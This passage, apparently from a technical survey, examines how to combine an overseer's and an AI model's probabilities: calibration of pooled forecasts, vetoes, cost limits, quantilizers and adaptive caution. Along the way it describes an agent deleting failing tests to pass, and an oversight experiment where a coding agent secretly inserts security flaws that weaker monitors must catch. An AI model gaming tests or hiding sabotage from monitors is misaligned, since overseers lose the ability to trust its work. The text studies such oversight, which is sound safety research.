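| Shared half the time | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Always the same | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The reports are identical in all three rows, so no pooling rule can work out the correct probability from the reports alone.

An overseer's model and the model it oversees often learn from much the same text, and one may have started as a copy of the other. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than the multiplicative pool assumes. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) concludes from decades of research that combining forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy when they are based on the same or heavily overlapping information. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds that language models' errors are strongly correlated and shows that, as a result, adding more models cannot reduce the error below a certain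 level.

Football forecasts illustrate how large the overlap can be. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw or an away win in 104 matches. The average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.943. Good forecasters' predictions correlate even without shared evidence, because they all track the truth. But two signals that are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, have a correlation of only 0.36. These models were far from perfect, so most of their agreement probably came from shared information.

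Developers with records of past cases can measure the overlap directly by taking the cases in which both models gave about 0.8 and counting how often the answer was yes. In 100 such cases, they would expect about 94 yes answers if the models' evidence were independent and about 80 if it were identical, a difference large enough to detect. They should count each type of question separately, since two models' evidence may overlap almost entirely on common programming errors but much less on a company's internal code.

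### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are not calibrated

In the example with independent signals, the linear pool gives 0.80 when the correct figure is 0.94. This is a general problem. Hora (2004) proved in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* that a weighted average of two different calibrated distributions for a continuous quantity is never calibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved the corresponding result for yes/no forecasts.

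The yes/no case has a short proof. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts, and let p = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂ be their linear pool, with w strictly between 0 and 1. For any calibrated forecast, the average of the forecast times y equals the average of the forecast squared. For example, in the cases with a forecast of 0.8, y averages 0.8, so the product averages 0.64. Since both members are calibrated,

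average of p · y = w · (average of p₁²) + (1 − w) · (average of p₂²)

Expanding the square of p gives

p² = w · p₁² + (1 − w) · p₂² − w · (1 − w) · (p₁ − p₂)²

and therefore

average of p · y − average of p² = w · (1 − w) · (average of (p₁ − p₂)²)

If the pool were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is zero only if the two forecasts are always equal. Otherwise it is positive and the pool is underconfident, meaning that on balance events happen more often than the pool predicts when p is high and less often when p is low.

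*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives a proof that also covers numerical quantities such as tomorrow's temperature. The proof uses the probability each forecast gave to values up to the one that occurred. If a forecast is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of its members' probabilities, so if the members are calibrated, its variance is below 1/12 unless they always agree. Outcomes therefore fall too rarely in the tails of the pooled distribution, which is too wide.

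The disagreement that makes the linear pool underconfident also makes it more accurate than its average member. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classical identity that the squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus a disagreement term. With two members, this term is w · (1 − w) · (p₁ − p₂)², as in the proof. With independent signals, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.13, and the correct probabilities would lower it to 0.12. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends both results to a large family of scoring rules and proves that averaging quantiles, a popular alternative to averaging probabilities, does not preserve full calibration either.

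Averaging log-odds, as the geometric pool does, does not solve the problem when the members have separate evidence. Gneiting and Ranjan cite proofs by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera that, in several special cases, averaging different calibrated yes/no forecasts on a transformed scale cannot give the exact answer. They expect this to hold generally when the weights add up to one. They also construct a case in which the exact answer is a weighted sum on such a scale, with each weight greater than one.

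These theorems assume calibrated members, but real forecasters are often overconfident. Averaging their forecasts reduces that overconfidence, which Gneiting and Ranjan offer as one reason for the linear pool's practical success. A developer who improves each member's calibration separately may therefore make the average underconfident.

### Correcting the pool afterwards

The beta-transformed linear pool corrects this underconfidence with a curve fitted to past results. For a yes/no event it is

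corrected probability = B( w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂ )

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters. If both parameters are 1, the curve leaves the pool unchanged. Equal parameters above 1 push probabilities away from one half. With both parameters at 3, the curve turns 0.80 into 0.942, 0.20 into 0.058 and 0.50 into 0.50, which almost exactly corrects the pool in the example with independent signals.

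Gneiting and Ranjan tested the method on simulated forecasts of a number. Each of three calibrated forecasters saw one shared piece of information and one private piece. The researchers fitted the curve and the weights on 500 cases and tested them on another 500:

| | Variance of the records (target 0.083) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 0.085 | −1.99 |
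| Linear pool | 0.066 | −1.92 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | −1.89 |

The linear pool beat every forecaster despite its poor calibration, and the correction improved it further.

A curve fitted once can become outdated. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) update the curve after every outcome, and some versions also use the shape of the current forecast to predict its error. They also replace the beta curve with a more flexible spline, because the beta curve's two parameters can correct a forecast's centre and width but not errors with several peaks. In tests on nine exchange rates and US inflation, calibration generally improved, but accuracy improved mainly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. This is because, by their analysis, recalibration can raise the average log score by at most the KL divergence between the actual distribution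 of the records and a uniform one. If the pool is nearly calibrated, this limit is close to zero, and a poorly fitted curve makes the forecast worse. For an overseer and a model, retraining either one or changing the pooling weights is a reason to check the curve again.

### Results from pooling language models' forecasts

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests how well learned weights work for language models. Peng and colleagues evaluated 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. They put the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, identified the most accurate one in each, and combined pairs of weaker ones. Linear pooling with learned weights matched or beat the group's best forecaster for 28 percent of the 1,121 pairs, compared with 6 percent for a simple average. Log-odds pooling did so for 7 percent of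 pairs with learned weights and 5 percent with equal weights.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the best forecaster under learned linear pooling. These pairs were picked using the test results, so a developer who has to choose a pair beforehand should expect less. Adding more models helped little, as the count was 12 groups with three forecasters and 11 with four or five.

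Learned linear pooling was also better calibrated. Its calibration error was no higher than that of the group's best forecaster for 69 percent of pairs, compared with 26 percent for learned log-odds pooling. This may be partly because its weights do not have to add up to one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, for instance, turn two forecasts of 0.8 into 0.64, so the rule can correct a shared tendency to overestimate while it pools. However, recalibrating the individual forecasters did not generally explain the gains. Without the constraint on its weights, the rule also no longer satisfies unanimity, since it can return a different probability from the one all the forecasters gave.

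Aitchison and colleagues asked which models to combine when a system is limited to five forecasts per question. On 113 yes/no questions, the best combination used four different models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from the other models' forecasts. The sample was small, and the researchers treat the order of the contributions as more reliable than their exact sizes.

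Training data can also distort the check, because it may include the outcomes a model is supposed to predict. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. The apparent advantage of frontier models over small ones was 35.8 percent at first but only 8.9 percent on questions resolved after every model's training data ended. On those questions, a logistic regression and a small neural network, both trained on earlier questions, beat every individual model and all four classical rules, including the simple average and the log-odds average. A developer who sets an overseer's weight from past cases should likewise use cases that could not have been in either model's training data, because otherwise the weight may reflect memorized outcomes.

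### What a reward does to calibrated probabilities

Fine-tuning can destroy a reference policy's calibration. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's log-odds between two answers are the reference's plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose a calibrated reference gives one of two answers a probability of 0.80, and that answer earns one more point of reward than the other. With β = 0.5, its odds are multiplied by e², rising from 4:1 to about 30:1. Its probability becomes 0.97, although it is still right only 80 percent of the time.

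The increase would be justified if the reward carried new, independent evidence. A signal that is right 88 percent of the time provides evidence worth a factor of e², about 7.4. A reward that only reflects what raters already expected adds no new evidence, so the shared signal counts twice, as in the multiplicative pool.

Even a perfectly accurate grader causes overconfidence. Suppose it gives one point to every right answer and none to wrong ones, and the model's likelier answer is right 80% of the time, but the model can't identify the exceptions. The likelier answer then scores 0.8 points on average and the other 0.2. This gap of 0.6 raises the probability of the likelier answer from 0.80 to 0.93 at β = 0.5, and toward 1 as β shrinks. Always choosing the likelier answer gives the best chance of being right, so the combined policy is good for answering questions, but its probabilities overstate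 how often that answer is right.

Temperature scaling, which multiplies all log-odds by one fitted constant, does not fully reverse the change. In the first case, with the extra point, a constant of 0.41 brings 0.97 back to 0.80. But on a question where the reference gave 0.60, the same reward raises the probability to 0.92, and the same constant brings it back only to 0.73. This happens because the reward added a fixed amount to the log-odds, which multiplying by one constant cannot undo for every question.

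### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Measurements of real models mostly show the same direction of change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no fine-tuning, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It attributes this partly to the benchmarks developers use to measure progress. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. The conversational format also contributes, because tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

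*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Averaging over rewordings did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. If an overseer checks calibration with only one standard prompt, the result may therefore not hold for the prompts users write.

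Supervised fine-tuning has less predictable effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 measures of confidence with six models and three datasets, and found that calibration could change substantially during training. One more pass through the training data caused a drop of as much as 0.29 in the score for how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. Developers therefore need to repeat the calibration check for each version they deploy.

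One remedy is to recover the base model's confidence. *BaseCal* (2026) found overconfidence after Olmo2's post-training stages and corrects it with signals from the base model, without needing the right answers. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, but also that it tends to be too high.

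Developers can also reward calibration directly. Suppose a model that is right with probability q outputs a confidence of c and receives a penalty of (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. The expected penalty is lowest when c = q. For an answer that is right 80 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.80 and 0.19 at a confidence of 0.97.

The right incentive is not enough if the model never tries other confidence levels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models start with nearly all their stated confidence at a few high values, and that this pattern persists through reinforcement learning. The paper's method, CalibSFT, adds supervised training before reinforcement learning. It bases each confidence target on how often the model solves the question and whether the particular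 answer was right, and it balances the examples across low and high confidence. This reduced calibration error across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning algorithms, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Vetoes are not forecasts

Calibration and a hard veto can require different probabilities for the same action. In the earlier example, reviewers find that one failing test in a hundred should have been deleted, so a calibrated forecast that deletion is right would be 0.01. An overseer who forbids deletion still wants the agent to delete tests with probability zero, because the ban limits what the agent may do, whatever the overseer believes about the test.

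If one number serves both purposes, correcting it for one damages it for the other. A recalibration curve fitted to the reviewers' findings would raise the zero to 0.01 and remove the veto. The beta curve leaves an exact zero unchanged, but the linear pool has already replaced the overseer's zero with a positive probability. In the coding example, the curve with both parameters at 3 lowers the pool's probability of deletion from 0.125 to about 0.03 after rescaling, which does not restore the veto.

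Some conventions that suit forecasts would be dangerous in a policy. Aitchison and colleagues keep every pooled forecast between 0.05 and 0.95, so that a single confident mistake cannot ruin the log score. If the same limits applied to an agent choosing whether to delete a test, it would delete the test at least 5% of the time. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* sets the pooled forecast to 0.5 when one forecaster gives 0 and another gives 1. If the 0 were an overseer's ban on an action and the 1 were a model's firm intention to take it, the agent would take the action half the time.

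These conflicts are a good reason to keep forecasts separate from the action policy. One part of the system would estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a quick patch is correct or that the overseer would object to it. Developers could pool these estimates according to how much evidence the sources share, recalibrate them against results, and train the forecasting part with a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. The action policy would use these forecasts but take its prohibitions from the overseer.

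Suppose the agent may apply a quick patch without asking only if the patch has at least a 0.90 probability of being correct. Two models each give 0.80. If their evidence is independent, the pooled forecast is 0.94 and the agent can apply the patch. If they have the same evidence, the forecast should stay at 0.80 and the agent should ask for help. A multiplicative pool would let it proceed in both cases, and with shared evidence one patch in five would be wrong.

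Forecasts of success and of objections can also be combined as probabilities of different events. If a patch works with probability a, the overseer would object with probability b, and the two events are independent, then the patch works and draws no objection with probability a · (1 − b). For a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, this is 0.56. Tammet and colleagues analyse this formula as a rule for support with a veto. Independence is a strong assumption here, since overseers tend to object to patches that look likely to fail.

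Separation also creates problems. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts about its own work can make them come true, for example by predicting a clean test report and then deleting the failing test. Developers can reduce this risk by scoring forecasts against results the agent can't alter, such as hidden tests, and by keeping the forecasting reward out of the action policy's training. The veto also removes the evidence needed to check forecasts about forbidden actions, because the agent never takes them. Reviewers can supply that evidence by judging a sample of blocked proposals. If they find that one blocked deletion in a hundred would have been right, the forecast probability that a deletion is right becomes 0.01, but the agent's probability of deleting a test stays at zero unless the overseer changes the rule.

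## Checking limits on cost and risk

A cost limit caps a policy's average cost over all the outputs it might produce, whereas a veto rules out a particular output. If both policies meet a cost limit, their linear pool meets it too, though it can still produce an output that one of them vetoes. The geometric pool never produces a vetoed output, but it can far exceed a cost limit that both policies meet.

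### Limits that both policies meet

Expected costs average in the same way as expected accuracy does in a whole-output linear pool. With weight w on the overseer, the pool's expected cost is

w · cost(o) + (1 − w) · cost(m)

If both policies stay within a limit, their weighted average does too. The same holds for several limits at once, such as one on lost data and one on spending.

The geometric pool can exceed a risk limit that both policies meet. Suppose there are three outcomes, only the third is harmful, and the policies are o = (0.9, 0, 0.1) and m = (0, 0.9, 0.1). The first two outcomes get zero probability because one policy rules each of them out. The third has a weighted geometric mean of 0.1 at any weight, and since it is the only outcome left, rescaling raises its probability to 1.

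| | First outcome | Second outcome | Harmful outcome | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's policy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| Model's policy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | – |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Minimum pool with abstention | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each policy causes harm 10 percent of the time, but their geometric pool, multiplicative pool and rescaled minimum all cause it every time. The harmful outcome is the only one to which both policies give a nonzero probability, so a system that always acts and never chooses an outcome that either policy rules out must choose it. A system can respect both policies' vetoes and stay within the limit only if it can abstain.

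Small probabilities cause the same problem as exact zeros, though less severely. With o = (0.89, 0.01, 0.10) and m = (0.01, 0.89, 0.10), the equally weighted geometric pool causes harm 35 percent of the time.

If no cost is negative and both policies meet a limit, the geometric pool's cost is at most that limit divided by Z. A weighted geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic one, so before rescaling the geometric pool's cost is no higher than the linear pool's, which meets the limit. Rescaling then divides the cost by Z. In the three-outcome example Z is 0.1, and harm rises by the full factor of ten that the bound allows. In the coding example Z is 0.793, so the pool could exceed a limit that both policies met by at most 26 percent.

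The linear pool's guarantee is of little use if the model doesn't meet the limit. In the coding example, where a quick patch costs 1 and a deletion 10, the overseer's expected cost is 0.20 and the model's is 2.9. To keep the linear pool's expected cost under a limit of 0.25, the overseer needs a weight of about 0.98. A veto limits an action's probability to zero, so the linear pool breaks it by giving any weight to a model that sometimes takes the action.

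### Capping the ratio to a trusted policy

A developer who doesn't know the model's cost can instead cap how much more likely any action becomes than it is under the overseer's policy. Consensus sampling enforces this cap by abstaining. A quantilizer enforces it without abstaining, because it draws its actions from the overseer's policy and uses a score only to rank them.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes them, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, sorted by expected utility. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the overseer might do. Keeping a fraction q and rescaling multiplies each surviving probability by 1/q, and an action at the cutoff gets only the probability that is left over. Therefore

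quantilizer(y) ≤ o(y) / q

Multiplying by a nonnegative cost and summing over all outputs shows that the expected cost is at most 1/q times the overseer's.

Suppose the faulty grader from the fine-tuning example gives the coding agent the most points for deleting the test, followed by a quick patch, a careful fix and a request for help, in that order. The overseer deletes the test one time in a million.

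| q | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete the test | Expected cost | Highest cost allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overseer's policy) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | nearly 1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | nearly 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 20.00 |

Deletion has the highest score throughout but stays rare. Requests for help disappear even at q = 0.5, because the grader gives them nothing.

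A similar method is to sample n actions from the overseer's policy and take the one with the highest score. This method can choose an action only if it is among the n samples, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times its probability under the overseer's policy.

A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee because it applies to an average of log-ratios. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a divergence of at most log(1/0.37), or about 1 nat, and deletes the test at most 2.7 times in a million. But, as in the fine-tuning example, a limit of 1 nat alone permits almost one deletion in ten decisions. Kwa and colleagues show that raising an output's probability from a tiny p to a much larger but still small α requires a divergence of approximately α · log(α/p), so raising the probability of deletion from one in a million to one in a hundred requires only about 0.09 nats. If a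 deletion cost a million points, this change would raise the expected cost from 1 point to 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most 10.

A KL limit does control expected cost when individual costs are bounded. If costs lie between 0 and C, Pinsker's inequality implies that expected cost rises by at most C · √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence in nats. With costs of up to 10 and a divergence of 0.09 nats, this bound is about 2.1, which is far too high for an overseer whose ceiling is 0.25.

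The largest ratio matters because nobody knows in advance which actions have hidden costs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that the worst case puts all the hidden cost on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Among policies with the same cap on that factor, the quantilizer has the highest score, so it gives the best guarantee.

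The proof fails if an action can have a hidden benefit. Suppose a request for help has a cost of −1 because it prevents later trouble. The overseer's expected cost is then −0.10, but the quantilizer with q = 0.5 never asks for help and still has a cost of 0.40. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only copying the trusted policy has any guarantee. The forum post *when to use quantilization* treats unlimited effects in both directions as the right model for fully general autonomous tasks, and leaves open whether important narrower tasks meet Taylor's condition.

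Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained on those points leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations did better than agents trained on the flawed scores in all three games. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents learned an approximation from a limited number of recordings.

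Repetition weakens the guarantee further. MIRI's announcement says that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. As with consensus sampling, the factors for each action multiply, so with q = 0.1 a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the overseer's policy. Applying the method once to whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but requires sampling and scoring whole plans.

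### Averaging the actions themselves

The proof for linear pools applies to mixing probabilities, where the system always does something that one of the policies would do. Controllers for wheelchairs and robotic arms often use a weighted average of the person's command and the software's instead. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes this practice, called linear blending, as the de facto standard in shared control.

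Trautman points out that the average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe, as in the earlier example of the wheelchair and the obstacle. Unequal weights don't necessarily help. If the obstacle is one metre wide and the two paths pass one metre to either side of its centre, any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 on the person's path produces a collision.

Blending commands costs no more than mixing policies when the cost is convex, meaning that the cost of an average is never more than the average of the costs. For example, if energy use grows with the square of speed, blending speeds of 1 and 3 equally gives a cost of 4, while choosing between them with equal probability costs 5 on average. Collisions are different because the safe paths lie on both sides of an unsafe region, so the average of two safe paths can pass through it.

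Trautman also proves that linear blending is a special case of a probabilistic model, in which a normal distribution centred on the person's command is multiplied by another centred on the software's. The robot follows the peak of the product, which is the weighted average of the two commands. Blending is therefore a multiplicative pool of two normal distributions, and it fails for the same reason as the geometric pool in the three-outcome example. The person's distribution gives the software's preferred path a very low probability, and vice versa, so the product peaks at a compromise that neither favours.

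Trautman's alternative keeps several possible paths for the software, each with a probability, and favours those close to what the person seems to want. If the person seems to want to go left, the robot follows the software's left-hand path instead of an average of left and right.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) searched systematically for failures in shared control. It simulated a person using a joystick to guide a robotic arm toward one of several bottles. The search varied the positions of the bottles and the errors in the person's movements, and kept the worst result for each combination of error size and distance between bottles. The scenarios it found for linear blending confirmed earlier theoretical findings about the method, and some of the study's scenarios also occurred on a real arm. A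 more sophisticated method that infers the person's goal also failed in some scenarios. When two bottles stood one behind the other, the arm never reached the right one, even with nearly perfect input.

### Weights that depend on the situation

Mixing probabilities avoids these collisions and also works for commands such as "up" and "down", which have no sensible average. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, use a linear pool whose weight depends on the state s, meaning the situation the robot is in:

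blend(a|s) = b(s) · person(a|s) + (1 − b(s)) · software(a|s)

In their example, a person and software jointly steer a wheelchair, which has to reach an exit without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. The designer gives the person a low weight, such as 0.1, in places where a collision is likely. The method then computes a policy for the software so that the blend meets a formal specification and departs as little as possible from the person's own policy. The specification might limit the probability of a collision to 1 percent and cap the expected cost of reaching the exit.

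The weights limit what the software can prevent. If the person would steer into the vacuum cleaner with probability 0.8 and has a weight of 0.1, the blended policy will do so at least 8 percent of the time, whatever the software proposes. The software can veto this only if the person's weight in that state is zero.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) turns the search for the software's policy into a series of convex optimization problems, which computers can solve efficiently. It also allows specifications about order and time, such as patrolling certain regions while avoiding enemy aircraft. In both papers, the guarantee assumes that the person behaves like a model learned from earlier recordings, so the blend could break its limit if the person is more tired or distracted than in those recordings.

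State-dependent weights are necessary because mixing policies at every step doesn't average the risks of whole runs. Jansen and colleagues give an example with two choices. At the first, a risky action leads to the second choice with probability 0.6 and a safer action with probability 0.4. Otherwise the run ends safely. At the second, the risky action leads to a bad state with probability 0.6 and the safer one with probability 0.4. Suppose one policy takes the risky action first and the safer one second, and another does the reverse. Each reaches the bad state with probability 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24. A controller that mixes them equally at both choices reaches it with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, which exceeds a limit of 0.24 that both policies meet. The increase is small here, but in the earlier "delete tests" example, step-by-step mixing raised a risk from zero to one in four.

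### How often each state and action occurs

An occupancy measure restores the simple argument about averages. It records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. One common definition is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · sum over times t of γ^t · ( probability of being in s and taking a at time t )

where γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by (1 − γ) makes the values add up to one. A policy's long-run cost is then the sum of d(s, a) · c(s, a) over all states and actions. Because this sum is linear in d, a weighted average of two occupancy measures meets every cost limit that both of them meet.

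Every such average also belongs to a real policy. The only requirements for a valid occupancy measure are that no value is negative and that the visits to each state match the flow into it from the starting point and from other states. Averaging preserves both. The policy that produces the average is

policy(a|s) = d(s, a) / ( sum over all actions a′ of d(s, a′) )

This amounts to weighting each policy in a state by how often that policy reaches the state. In the example with two choices, the first policy reaches the second choice with probability 0.6, and the other policy reaches it with probability 0.4. Mixing the two equally at the first choice therefore gives the first policy a weight of 0.6 at the second. The bad state then follows with probability 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.48, and the total risk is 0.5 · 0.48 = 0.24, as required. As with whole-output linear pools of text, the overseer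 has little or no influence in states that only the model visits.

Occupancy measures also show why a policy with similar action probabilities can have very different results. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients and earns reward for saving money. Slightly smaller doses barely change the action probabilities at each step, but over time they push the patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. This keeps costs in check because

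increase in expected cost ≤ ( standard deviation of the cost under the trusted policy ) · √( chi-squared divergence )

In the insulin simulation, the trusted policy had a true score of −72.6 thousand. Training without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. The usual KL penalty on action probabilities gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the trusted policy, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures gave −47.6 thousand. These are medians over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. In practice, developers would have to choose the strength without seeing the true score. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for agents that act over many steps.

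In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use occupancy measures to combine the policies of several people who want different things. Adding up their reward functions would be arbitrary, because doubling one person's rewards changes the total but not what that person wants. Instead, they treat the set of all valid occupancy measures as a geometric shape and measure how much of its volume each person ranks below a given policy. They prove that there is always a policy that every person ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of all policies. The shape's centre of mass has this property whatever the people want, so they search for a policy that every person is guaranteed to rank above a larger share.

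Another of their rules gives each group of people a veto in proportion to its size. With n people, each person in turn removes the policies they like least, up to about 1/n of the total volume, and the final policy comes from those that remain.

In simulations, five people each cared about a different one of five warehouses, but an inspector could visit only one warehouse at a time. Maximizing total reward nearly ignored one person and produced a Gini index, a measure of inequality, of 0.44. Calculating the share of other policies that a policy beat for each person, and maximizing the lowest of those shares, reduced the index to 0.02.

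An overseer would need more than an equal share of the vetoes. An overseer's two main demands are easy to express with occupancy measures. A ban on action a in state s means d(s, a) = 0, and a cost limit means that a weighted sum of the d(s, a) values stays below a set number. A developer can impose these conditions first and then apply any of the rules to the policies that remain. If no policy meets all the conditions, the developer finds out before the agent acts. The method requires a model of the environment and a manageable number of states. The warehouse simulation had 243 states, but an agent that reads and writes text has far too many to list.

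### Adjusting caution as results come in

All these guarantees depend on knowing costs or probabilities in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust an agent's caution from observed results instead. At each step, the agent scores several candidate actions by their usefulness, U. One candidate is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores every candidate. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline, and the system picks the action with the highest

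U − λ · Δ

After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adds η · (loss − α) to λ, where α is the highest acceptable average loss and η sets the size of the adjustments. A violation makes the system more cautious, and every safe action makes it slightly less cautious.

The proof works by bounding λ. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never causes a loss and that every other action gets some penalty. With finitely many situations and actions, the system therefore always chooses the baseline once λ exceeds some value L. Losses then stop and λ falls again, so it never rises above L + η. Since λ changes only through the adjustments, the total loss can exceed its target by at most (L − λ₀)/η + 1, where λ₀ is the starting value. With L = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, that is at most 11 violations beyond the target, however long the system runs. The bound holds even if an adversary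 chooses the situations.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches. The least thorough patch was the baseline.

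| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but at the 5 percent target it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the baseline from the agent without oversight. The trade-off between safety and performance was better in a text-based adventure game that records ethical violations. With a target of 15 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent without reducing the agent's reward.

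The method targets a rate of violations and does not try to prevent each one. With the settings used for the software problems and a target of 5 percent, one flawed patch raises λ by 0.285 and each safe patch lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe patches offset one flawed one. Overman and Bayati therefore say the method suits frequent, tolerable violations better than extremely rare catastrophes. The method also depends on detecting violations. If detection is delayed by no more than a fixed maximum, the delay adds only a limited number of violations, but a security flaw that nobody discovers counts as a success and makes the system less cautious.
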